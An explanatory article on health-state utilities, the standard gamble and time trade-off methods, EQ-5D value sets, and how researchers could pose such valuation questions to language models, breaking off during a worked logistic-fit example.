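# Measuring how language models value health and harm with the standard gamble and the time trade-off

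## What is a health-state utility, and why ask a language model for one?

A health-state utility is a number for how good it is to live in a given condition of health. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and a condition that people judge worse than being dead gets a negative score. Health economists work out utilities from people's choices, usually those of the general public, and the bodies that decide which treatments a health service will pay for rely on them. The two classic methods are the standard gamble, in which a respondent weighs a risk of death against living with an illness, and the time trade-off, in which a respondent says how many years of life they would give up to be rid of it. Researchers could put the same questions to a language model, a program that writes text by predicting how it continues.

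Suppose a person faces ten years of severe chronic pain, with no other health problem, and then death. Nearly everybody would prefer ten years in full health, and nearly everybody would prefer the pain alone to the pain and an inability to walk. Ranking these conditions is easy. It is much harder to say whether nine healthy years would be better than the ten painful ones, or seven, or five. A health service needs this kind of answer, and not just a ranking, because its budget may force it to choose between a drug that relieves pain for thousands of people and one that gives a few hundred people another year of life.

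A *health state* is a described condition of health that lasts a stated time, such as "severe pain, no other problems, for ten years". Multiplying the utility of a state by its duration in years gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at a utility of 0.7 give 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs, as many as seven years in full health. A treatment that raised those ten years to 0.9 would add two QALYs, and so would one that left them at 0.7 and added two years in full health. The multiplication assumes that the tenth year in pain is exactly as bad as the first, which may not hold because people can get used to pain or be worn down by it.

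### Five digits for a state of health

Most health-state utilities in use are for states described with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire from the EuroQol Group, an international network of researchers. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels: no problems (1), slight problems (2), moderate problems (3), severe problems (4), and extreme problems or "unable to" (5). The five levels, written in that order of dimensions, form a code for the health state, so full health is 11111. Somebody whose only problem is slight difficulty walking about is in state 21111, while 53555 means unable to walk about, moderate problems washing or dressing, unable to do usual activities, extreme pain or discomfort, and extreme anxiety or depression. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible codes.

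A *value set* is a table that turns every code into a utility. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, built one for England from interviews with 996 people, each of whom did ten time trade-off tasks and made seven choices between pairs of states. In the resulting model each problem takes a fixed amount off 1:

| Dimension | Slight (2) | Moderate (3) | Severe (4) | Extreme or unable (5) |
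|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.207 | 0.274 |
| Self-care | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.203 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.162 | 0.184 |
| Pain/discomfort | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 0.335 |
| Anxiety/depression | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.285 | 0.289 |

So 21111 has a utility of 1 − 0.058 = 0.942. Severe pain alone (11141) has a utility of 0.724, so ten years of it are worth 7.24 QALYs. This roughly answers the question about healthy and painful years for the English public of 2012–13. For 53555, the five subtractions total 1.162, so the utility is −0.162, which means the state is valued as worse than being dead.

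The table also shows how much worse one level is than another, which a ranking cannot. Going from slight to moderate pain lowers utility by 0.021, and going from moderate to severe pain lowers it by 0.192, about nine times as much. The difference between severe and extreme anxiety is only 0.004. People may feel that the two are almost equally bad, or they may have trouble telling the words apart. Devlin and Krabbe (2013), in *The development of new research methods for the valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, had warned that respondents might find "severe" and "extreme" hard to distinguish.

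These utilities depend on who was asked and how, as much as on the health states themselves. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, never adopted the England values. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) recounts that a review for the health department had raised concerns about some of the interviews and the modelling, though those findings remain contested. Since 27 August 2026 NICE has used a newer UK set, which Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, derived from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. The worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.285 in the England set, −0.567 in the UK set and −0.733 in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*. The choice of set matters most for people who are very ill. When Cheng and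 colleagues scored the same questionnaires with the England and UK sets, respondents who called their own health very bad averaged 0.313 on the England values and 0.243 on the UK ones. There is no external gold standard for deciding which set is right, so anyone who compares a language model's utilities with human ones has to specify which population the human values came from.

### What entitles anyone to a scale

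A ranking can always be written as numbers, but arithmetic on those numbers is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with four options numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. An even chance of the 2 or the 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average for an even chance of the 0 or the 5. If the top option is renumbered from 5 to 10, the ranking stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first.

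Frank Ramsey proposed measuring utility by asking people about gambles in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The questioner offers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raises the chance of Cardiff until the traveller finds the lottery as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The standard gamble is the same procedure with full health in place of Cardiff, an illness in place of Bangkok and death in place of Amsterdam.

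The reasoning depends on *expected utility*, the theory that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences fit this formula exactly when they obey four axioms. Completeness requires that the chooser can rank any two options or judge them equal. It is not obvious that anyone should be able to do this for, say, two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence is that a person with circular preferences would repeatedly pay to swap one option for another and end up with the option they started with.

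Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For health, this means that for any illness that falls between full health and death, some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for a cure. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street, which carries a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

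Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. It requires that a choice between two gambles not depend on what they have in common. Maurice Allais devised a case with a hundred lottery tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options pay nothing instead, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. No set of utilities can reproduce both choices, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their choices or the axiom should be abandoned.

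If all four axioms hold, the utilities are fixed except for the zero point and the size of the unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Differences can then be compared, so going from 0.5 to 0.7 is twice the improvement of going from 0.8 to 0.9. By convention, health economists set dead at 0 and full health at 1. This does not show that the distance from death to full health matters equally to two different people, though averaging utilities across respondents requires a similar assumption. If a model and a person both have a utility of 0.6 for some illness, the theorem implies only that they place it at the same point between death and full health.

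### How a language model comes to choose

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. If the prompt describes two lives and requires the answer "A" or "B", the choice depends on the probabilities of those two letters. A model that assigns A a probability of 0.8 will return A in about eight calls out of ten.

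A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Write z for the raw score that the model gives each letter and T for the temperature. Leaving other tokens aside,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)/T))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A 73% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. If the scores are equal, the model picks each option half the time at any temperature. The standard gamble and the time trade-off are used to find the point where a respondent considers two options equally good. For a model, this is the point where it picks each option half the time, so temperature affects how sharply its choices switch around that point but not where the point is.

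Each call to a model normally starts with only the text of the prompt, so a researcher can repeat a question hundreds of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. An interviewer can't do this with a person. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) ran each prompt 20 times on each of 82 models, in separate calls. Twenty calls give only a rough estimate of how often a model chooses an answer. When the true share is near half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

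The picture of two competing letters fits older models best. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and the final letter depends heavily on that reasoning. The probability of A is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, and the practical way to estimate it is to make many calls. Researchers have also lost control of some settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that changes the temperature from its default. It reasons by default, though a developer can turn this off at all but the two highest effort settings, and it returns the reasoning blank unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists GPT-6 Astra among the models whose reasoning cannot be switched off. The worst case for an experimenter is a setting that does nothing and gives no error, which is how Gemini models treat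 temperature, according to Nette's guide for web developers, *Options and Reasoning Effort*.

"Chooses" here means only that the model returns one option more often than the other. A forced choice hides any failure of completeness, because the model must return A or B even if it has nothing that deserves to be called a preference between them.

### Why anyone would want the number

The simplest reason to ask a model for health-state utilities is that people already ask models for advice about treatments, and advice about a risky operation involves some trade-off between harms, whether or not anybody has measured it. That trade-off may not be stable. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models tested gave different high-stakes advice when the same odds were presented as gains and as losses, and in the three examined more closely, the shift was larger than the variation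 between repeated runs. Emergency triage, the subject of *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), also requires deciding whose harm is worse. As models begin to take actions as well as give advice, for example by filling a clinic's cancelled appointments, they may make these trade-offs without a person looking at each case.

Researchers also use models in place of survey respondents, which is tempting because a value set takes a thousand or more interviews. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) used 20 personas, one for each combination of five age groups and four education levels, and began each prompt with one of them. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) based each detailed simulated respondent on an average of 175 answers from a real person, and each simpler one on only seven demographic facts.

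These uses need different numbers because a model's own choice, its prediction of what people would choose, and its recommendation can differ. A single prompt can blur the three. Given the ten years of severe pain and an alternative of seven healthy years, "Which do you choose?" asks for the model's own choice. "Which would most adults in England choose?" asks for a prediction. "My mother has to decide between these. Which should she take?" asks for a recommendation. Without contradicting itself, a model could predict that most people would take the seven years, recommend that the mother go by her own feelings about the pain, and pick the ten years when asked to choose for itself.

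Published experiments can easily confuse a model's own preferences with its beliefs or predictions about other people's. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of whether models' stated and revealed preferences agree, first asked whether people put looks above money in choosing a partner. It then told the model "You are Peter", gave Peter an income and two possible partners, and asked which one he liked. A gap between the two answers could be an inconsistency, but it could equally come from the change of question, because the first answer is a belief about people in general and the second is a guess about one invented man. Persona prompts have the same ambiguity. "You are 70 and have a degree; which do you choose?" is worded as a choice but mostly works as a request for a prediction.

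*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) is more careful about whose decision the model is asked to consider. Its vignettes are about what to tell someone whose cake was bad, and they come in three versions. One is about a third person, one is a request for advice from a user who tasted the cake, and one has the model itself speak to the baker. Health-state questions could be varied in the same way with very little extra work.

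The distinction matters for human respondents too. Value sets come from people who imagine their own health, whereas in priority-setting studies people say how the health system should share out its resources. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* calls these "genuinely different questions", and the answers do differ. The new UK values may favour treatments that extend life, while many people who take a society-wide view of end-of-life care would put quality of life first.

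The three questions also differ in how we can check the answers. We can test a prediction about adults in England with a survey, and we can at least compare a recommendation with what the patient wants. The model's own choice has no outside standard, so we can only check it internally, such as by testing whether it stays the same when the wording or protocol changes.

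## How do the standard gamble and the time trade-off turn choices into a number?

Both methods give a respondent two options and adjust one until the respondent finds them equally good. The standard gamble adjusts a risk of death, and the time trade-off adjusts a length of life. A simple formula converts the answer into a utility, but it is valid only for people who treat risk or time in a particular way.

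The standard gamble is von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery with health outcomes as the prizes. The time trade-off came from health research, where George Torrance, Warren Thomas and David Sackett introduced it in 1972 as a question that doesn't use probabilities. In 1976 Torrance compared both methods with a rating scale, on which people mark how good a state is, and his much-cited 1986 review explained how to carry them out. By the end of the century, the time trade-off was more common than the standard gamble. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, collected utilities from 164 articles and found that 40% came from time trade-offs, 31% from rating scales and 29% from standard gambles.

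### Trading a risk of death

Take ten years of severe pain with no other problems, followed by death. In the standard gamble, the respondent can have this for certain or can accept a treatment that might kill. With probability p the treatment gives ten years in full health, and otherwise it causes immediate death. Suppose that an imaginary respondent, Nora, answers like this:

| Question | Chance of full health | Chance of immediate death | Nora prefers | Her utility for the pain |
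|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | the treatment | below 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | the pain | above 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | the pain | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | the treatment | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | the pain | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| 6 | 80% | 20% | the treatment | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | neither | 0.7 |

The first question has an obvious answer and mainly checks that Nora has understood. The second shows whether she thinks the pain is worse than being dead. The questioner then alternates between high and low chances, so that her answers aren't anchored to a starting figure, and each answer narrows the range in which her indifference point can lie. Health economists call this narrowing *titration*.

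At the indifference point the two options have the same expected utility:

u(pain) = 0.7 × u(full health) + 0.3 × u(dead) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

So for any state Q that is better than dead, u(Q) = p. This result doesn't depend on how Nora feels about living longer, because the pain and the full health both last ten years. It does assume that she follows expected utility, which means she treats a 70% chance as 70% and weights her dislike of dying by the probability of death. Someone who refuses any risk of death gets a utility of 1 for severe pain, the same as for full health.

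### Trading years of life

In the time trade-off, Life B is the same ten years of severe pain and Life A is a shorter life of x years in full health. Both end in death. A common procedure starts with x at ten years, then zero, then five, and moves on from there in steps of a year or half a year. Nora answers:

| Question | Life A: years in full health | Life B: years in severe pain | Nora prefers | Her utility for the pain |
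|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Life A | below 1 |
| 2 | 0 (immediate death) | 10 | Life B | above 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | Life B | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | neither | 0.6 |

If she had still preferred Life B at six years but switched to Life A at seven, the next offer would have been six and a half. The smallest step is half a year out of ten, or 0.05 in utility, so one person's answer can't be more precise than that.

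If each year in full health is worth 1 and each year in pain is worth u, indifference between 10 years in pain and 6 years in full health means that u × 10 = 1 × 6, so u = 0.6. In general, if T years in state Q are worth the same as x years in full health, u(Q) = x/T.

Not every study titrates this way. *Do we agree on health state outcomes* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) reviewed twelve studies that compared time trade-offs with other measures. Five asked respondents for their indifference point in a single answer, two started at the top and worked down, and two did not report their procedure. This omission matters because the procedure can affect the indifference point people give.

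### How one person can have two utilities

Nora's severe pain is worth 0.7 by one method and 0.6 by the other, a difference of one QALY over ten years. Her choices are still consistent with each other, and may even fit expected utility theory perfectly.

The formula x/T is correct only if value is proportional to duration, so that ten healthy years are worth exactly ten times as much as one. Suppose Nora instead values t healthy years at t^0.7. Ten years are then worth about five times as much as one, because each further year adds less than the year before. If her utility for the pain really is 0.7, she is indifferent when

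x^0.7 = 0.7 × 10^0.7, so x = 10 × 0.7^(1/0.7) = 6.0

and the time trade-off reads 0.60. The years she gives up come at the end of her life, where they are worth least to her, so she parts with more of them than a proportional valuer would. In the standard gamble, the factor 10^0.7 appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

Health economists usually state the requirement as *constant proportional trade-off*, which means that the share of remaining life people would give up should not depend on how long that life is. Someone who would give up four years out of ten should also give up eight out of twenty. This condition is weaker than proportional value. Nora meets it, since she would accept twelve healthy years with a horizon of twenty, but her reading is still 0.1 too low. A researcher who varied only the horizon would find her answers consistent and miss the error.

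A question about healthy years alone would show that Nora doesn't value years in proportion to their number. Someone who did would consider an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death as good as five healthy years for certain, but Nora would accept 3.7. A researcher could use her answer to estimate her exponent at about 0.7 and correct her time trade-off value from 0.6 to 0.6^0.7 = 0.70. However, the correction uses a gamble, so it relies on expected utility, which the time trade-off was supposed to avoid.

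Discounting, or giving less weight to later years, also lowers the reading. At a continuous rate of 5% a year, t healthy years are worth (1 − e^(−0.05t))/0.05. A person who discounts at this rate and has a true utility of 0.7 would accept 6.4 healthy years in place of ten in pain, but 11.7 in place of twenty. The readings are 0.64 and 0.58, so this time asking about a second horizon does reveal the distortion.

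In practice, people's answers depend on the time horizon. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked members of the UK public to value three osteoarthritis states with both methods, using a ten-year horizon and one based on how long each person expected to live. Utilities tended to be lower with the personal horizon. Discounting could explain this in a time trade-off if people expected to live more than ten years, but not in a standard gamble, where the healthy and impaired lives last equally long. A fall there would need another explanation, such as a belief that pain becomes harder to bear over time.

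Even the ranking of symptoms may depend on how long they last. For *Time to tweak the TTO*, Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013) gave several versions of the time trade-off to 5,208 people online. Anxiety and depression lowered utilities the most in states that lasted ten years, but pain lowered them the most in states that lasted five. A single utility for each state, multiplied by the number of years, can't represent this change in ranking.

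### How big the gap is in real people

People's standard gamble utilities tend to be higher than their time trade-off utilities. The usual explanation is that people value later years less than earlier ones, as in Nora's case. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, considered this incomplete because people also violate expected utility. For example, loss aversion and distorted probabilities push standard gamble answers upwards.

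The size of the gap between the two methods is less certain than its direction. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008) pooled 27 studies in which the same people valued the same imagined health states on a rating scale and with at least one of the two choice methods. Standard gamble utilities were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the ratings. Time trade-off utilities were 0.04 standard deviations lower, with a confidence interval that included zero. That puts the standard gamble about a quarter of a standard deviation above the time trade-off.

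This figure is hard to use for two reasons. Most of the studies supplied only one half of the comparison, so the gap is indirect. The gap is also expressed in standard deviations of the differences between people's answers to two methods, so converting it to utilities requires knowing the size of that standard deviation. If it were 0.3, a quarter of it would be a gap of about 0.08, a little less than Nora's.

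Balázs and Brodszky pooled eight comparisons and estimated that time trade-off utilities were 0.01 lower than those from the other method, with a 95% credible interval from 0.04 lower to 0.02 higher. But two of the comparisons used a rating scale instead of a standard gamble, and most of the participants were patients who valued their own current health. Some of them were nearly well. In one study of people with short sight, the average time trade-off utility was 0.96, which left almost no room for another method to give a higher one.

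Even when the average difference is small, one person's two answers can differ a lot. In the same review, the intraclass correlation between the time trade-off and the other direct methods ranged from 0.11 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that each person's two answers always matched. The 2008 meta-analysis is the better guide for value sets, because value sets also come from people imagining illnesses that they mostly don't have. A researcher who gives somebody both methods should therefore expect the standard gamble to give a somewhat higher value, and should not treat such a gap as evidence of carelessness.

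### States worse than dead

Suppose Nora would rather die at once than spend ten years in state 53555, with its extreme pain and anxiety. No value of p or x in the questions above can express this, because she prefers even the worst offer, certain death, to the illness.

The standard gamble needs a new pair of options. One is now death for certain, and the other is a gamble with probability p of full health and probability 1 − p of the illness. At the indifference point,

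0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × u, so u = −p/(1 − p)

If Nora needs a 50% chance of full health before she will risk the illness, the illness has a utility of −1. If she needs a 90% chance, the utility is −9, and if she needs a 99% chance, it is −99.

The older form of the time trade-off has the same difficulty. Respondents choose between immediate death and a life of t years that begins with t − x years in the illness and ends with x healthy years. Setting the value of that life to zero gives the illness a utility of u = −x/(t − x). If t is ten years, someone who needs nine healthy years as compensation has a utility of −9, and someone who needs nine and a half has a utility of −19. A single answer of −19 can dominate a sample's average. If nineteen other people put the state at 0.8, the average of all twenty is −0.19.

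Researchers rescaled negative values so that none fell below −1, but Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, pointed out that the rules for doing so varied and were arbitrary. The simplest rule divides by t instead of t − x, which turns −9 into −0.9. A more serious concern was that people may think differently about the two kinds of question, which would put the positive and negative answers on different scales. Luo, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation*, noted that the answers in the large British study behind the previous UK values had a gap around zero, which is hard to explain if people were using one continuous scale.

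*Lead time* offers a way round this. The questioner adds ten years in full health to the start of Life B, so that it now consists of ten good years followed by ten in the illness, and asks how many healthy years in Life A would be as good. If healthy years count 1 each,

10 + 10u = x, so u = (x − 10)/10

The same formula gives a utility of 0.3 for an answer of thirteen years and −0.5 for an answer of five. The lowest possible answer, zero years, means giving up all ten good years to avoid the ten bad ones, and gives a utility of −1. Anyone who thinks the state is worse than that cannot express it.

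The addition on the left-hand side is valid only under *additive independence*, which means that the value of ten years in an illness doesn't depend on what came before or after. Delaying the illness by ten years must also not change its value. Versteegh and colleagues tested this by comparing lead time with *lag time*, in which the ten healthy years follow the illness. Both methods use the same formula, so they should give the same utilities if both assumptions hold. Over a twenty-year life, lead time gave utilities that were 0.25 higher on average, and the difference was larger for worse states.

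Discounting would produce this pattern. At 5% a year, a state with a true utility of 0.7 would be measured as 0.64 with lead time and 0.44 with lag time, and a state at −0.5 as −0.36 and −0.91, respectively. Janssen and colleagues, drawing on other comparisons, considered the effect of the order negligible. The online answers are weaker evidence than they look, because many respondents valued states at exactly zero, which suggests that many had not engaged with the task. Still, the disagreement affects estimates of how bad the worst illnesses are, and neither order gives the true utility for a person who discounts.

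The amount of lead time also seems to influence people's answers. In a Chinese sample of 368, Luo and colleagues gave some participants ten years of lead time before five years of illness, and others five. The average utility was 0.35 with ten years of lead time and 0.43 with five. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since ten years of lead time allows answers down to −2 and five years only down to −1. But Janssen and colleagues describe a similar tendency in earlier trials, where people who had more time to trade gave up more of it, even for states that were clearly not severe.

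### The composite version and its first test

Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) reviewed the different forms of the time trade-off in *Time trade-off* and found no scientific consensus on which is best. Most new EQ-5D value sets now use the EuroQol Group's compromise, the *composite* time trade-off. All respondents begin with the ordinary task and move to the lead-time version only if they would rather die immediately than live in the state.

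For 53555, Nora's interview might run as follows. She prefers ten healthy years to ten years in the state. She also prefers immediate death to the state, so the interviewer introduces the twenty-year Life B, which begins with ten healthy years. She prefers ten healthy years alone to Life B, but she would rather have Life B than five healthy years. She can't decide between Life B and six healthy years, so her utility for the state is (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4.

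Janssen and colleagues first tested this procedure in Rotterdam, where 121 people valued ten health states in face-to-face interviews. The digits in each state's code describe aspects of health, in order from mobility to anxiety, and a higher digit is worse.

| State | Mean utility | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21111 | 0.946 | 1.00 | 0.142 |
| 11221 | 0.940 | 1.00 | 0.120 |
| 12112 | 0.913 | 0.95 | 0.152 |
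| 33133 | 0.814 | 0.85 | 0.182 |
| 52221 | 0.703 | 0.80 | 0.357 |
| 44113 | 0.633 | 0.70 | 0.389 |
| 52324 | 0.420 | 0.50 | 0.529 |
| 55523 | 0.245 | 0.45 | 0.589 |
| 11145 | 0.176 | 0.40 | 0.627 |
| 53555 | −0.104 | 0.00 | 0.612 |

The means fall roughly as expected, from 0.946 for slight trouble walking to −0.104 for state 53555. But people agree much less about the worse states. For 11145, severe pain with extreme anxiety, the standard deviation is more than three times the mean. The medians of the severe states are well above their means because a minority of people gave strongly negative answers, some of them at the minimum of −1. The confidence interval for 53555 runs from −0.213 to 0.005, so we can't tell from this sample whether the state is, on average, worse than being dead.

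Respondents took between six and eight steps per state on average, with a median of seven, compared with medians of five and four in two earlier lead-time trials. They also spent a median of 68 seconds on each state, compared with 37 and 17 seconds in the earlier trials. Janssen and colleagues took this as a sign that people were deliberating. Although 95% of respondents found the task easy to understand, 60% said it was hard to decide where the two lives became equal. A titration always ends in a single figure, but for many of these people that figure may represent a range in which they had no clear preference.

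This was a test of whether the task was workable and gave sensible-looking results. Results passed if mild states scored high and severe ones low, which could also happen with a plain rating scale. The test therefore gives little reason to think that 0.420 is a truer utility for state 52324 than, say, 0.35. It is also somewhat unclear whose choice the number represents, because the instructions asked people to imagine the decision for "someone like you".

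The interviewer is an important part of the method. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, Jiang, Shaw and colleagues (2020) used the same 86 health states with 1,134 Americans who had an interviewer and 501 who answered online without one. They designed the online version to match the interviews, with a tutorial, practice tasks and a voice that read out each state. In the interviews, 22.7% of answers were negative, compared with 2.8% online. The range of modelled utilities was 1.307 with an interviewer and 0.600 online. Of the online respondents, 41.3% did not give the lowest utility to the worst state, 55555, compared with 12.2% of those who had an interviewer.

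### What is in use now

The UK value set that NICE now uses comes from composite time trade-off interviews held between January and September 2023, 92% of them by video call. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, each person valued ten states, and the study covered 102 of the 3,125 possible health states. The other 3,023 utilities come from a Tobit model fitted to those answers. Tobit regression is designed for data that pile up at a limit, as composite time trade-off answers do at −1.

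Researchers also use the method for illnesses that the five digits describe poorly. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, Stainer, Morgan and colleagues (2026) described six degrees of a rare disorder in which the skin blisters very easily, and obtained average utilities from 0.82 for the mildest to 0.54 for the most severe. As is common, they left out people who gave every state the same value, including anyone who refused to give up any time. This rule removes careless answers, but it would also remove anyone who sincerely would not shorten their life to avoid any illness, and so it lowers the average.

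The international protocol for EQ-5D studies includes interview software called the EuroQol Valuation Technology, or EQ-VT. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan* used version 2.1, which it identifies as the latest, and *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* followed the same version. Respondents first describe their own health. They then learn the task by imagining life in a wheelchair, in one example that is better than dead and one that is worse, and practise on a mild, a severe and an intermediate state. After that, they value the ten states whose values the study uses. In a separate block of questions, they choose the better of two states, with no mention of time or death.

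Between the two blocks, respondents review their answers. In the American interviews, which used version 2.0, the software listed the ten states in the order implied by each person's answers, and people could withdraw any answers they no longer agreed with. The 1,062 respondents whom the interviewers judged to have understood the task withdrew 1,234 answers, or about one in nine.

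## How can the two protocols be given to a language model?

No published study appears to have given a language model a standard gamble or a time trade-off over health states. The nearest work in health economics uses discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer, and had GPT-4 predict which of two treatments each one would take. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reports a similar test with decisions about accepting a kidney transplant. Both studies test how well a model predicts patients' choices, and neither measures an indifference point. Heijdra Suasnabar, in *Utilizing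 LLMs to Enhance Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, used a model to extend the EQ-5D questionnaire with patients' written comments, but did not have it value health states.

A workable procedure exists for money. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with a wait, extra distance, hunger or pain. It made each offer five times and defined the price of an inconvenience as the sum that a model accepts half the time. The average price across models was €4.56 for an hour's wait and €192.96 for pain at 50% intensity. The same design becomes a standard gamble if the offers vary a risk of death instead of euros, and a time trade-off if they vary a number of healthy years. Five calls per offer are too few, though, because the standard error of a share near one half is then 22 percentage points.

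### Writing the question

A standard gamble for a model could read like this:

> An adult you do not know will receive one of two options. The person's life is otherwise the same under both options.
>
> Option A: ten years with severe pain and no other health problems, followed by death.
>
> Option B: a treatment with an 80% chance of ten years in full health, followed by death, and a 20% chance of immediate, painless death.
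>
> Which option do you choose for this person? Reply with A or B only.

For the time trade-off, Option B becomes "seven years in full health, followed by death" and the rest stays the same.

If the researcher wants to compare a model's answers with those of human respondents, the prompt should describe the health state in the same words the respondents read. A code such as 11141 would be a poor substitute, partly because a model could more easily recall a published value for it. Small changes in how a prompt expresses severity can also change a model's choices. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) recounts earlier experiments by Keeling and colleagues, in which models played a game for points and one move came with a stated amount of pain. GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain when the prompt rated the pain from 1 to 10, but not when it used words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Claude 3.5 gave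 up points with both scales.

The prompt also shouldn't give the model a goal. In the version of the game in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells it to maximise points and says that picking 3 brings "a momentary feeling of pain". A model that picks 3 may give no weight to the pain, or it may just be following the instruction. The game is a reasonable way to test whether a mention of pain can override an instruction, but it would be a bad way to measure how much weight the model gives the pain.

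### Whose life is at stake

The prompt above has the model choose for a stranger. Researchers need to pick one perspective before they start querying the model, because averaging across perspectives would mix answers to different questions.

The most literal version of the human task would ask the model to choose for itself, but a model has no lifespan to trade. Ten years of pain could not happen to it, and "immediate death" has no obvious counterpart, because the end of a conversation, the withdrawal of a model from sale and the deletion of its weights are very different events. If the prompt ignores this, the model may answer as a person would on some calls and remark that it has no body on others. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The shared wording makes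 the two sets of choices easy to compare, but leaves it somewhat unclear what "for yourself" means to a model.

Asking about a patient avoids the problem that a model has no lifespan, because the patient has a human one. But good medical advice depends on what the patient wants, so a model may reasonably reply that the patient should decide. The researcher could add that this patient has no strong feelings either way, but few patients would feel that way about ten years of severe pain. Asking the model to choose for a stranger still involves a human lifespan, and the model has no known wishes to defer to, so this seems the best default for measuring the model's own valuation.

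Personas suit researchers who want to predict people's answers, but the wording of a persona can affect the results. Harada (2026), in *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash play fictional laypeople with symptoms and pick one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. In controlled reruns, describing the same persona in a short paragraph or in a list of attributes led to different actions about 80% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of the layout, because even repeated runs of the same prompt often disagreed. The overall mix of actions changed less, by 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

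Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that simulated respondents must give plausible scores and also vary in their answers as people do. This standard is hard to meet for health-state values, because people can disagree widely about severe states, as they did in the Rotterdam trial, where Janssen and colleagues found clusters of answers at −1 and 0. A hundred personas that all valued such a state close to the human average would misrepresent the population.

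### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends a model the standard gamble prompt with five different chances of full health, 20 times for each chance, using a new conversation every time. The gamble can come first or second and can be labelled A or B, so each prompt has four versions. Each version gets five of the 20 calls.

| Chance of full health (p) | Gamble chosen, out of 20 | Share | Share on the fitted curve |
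|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 17 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95% | 93% |

The researcher then fits a logistic curve,

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(p − m)))

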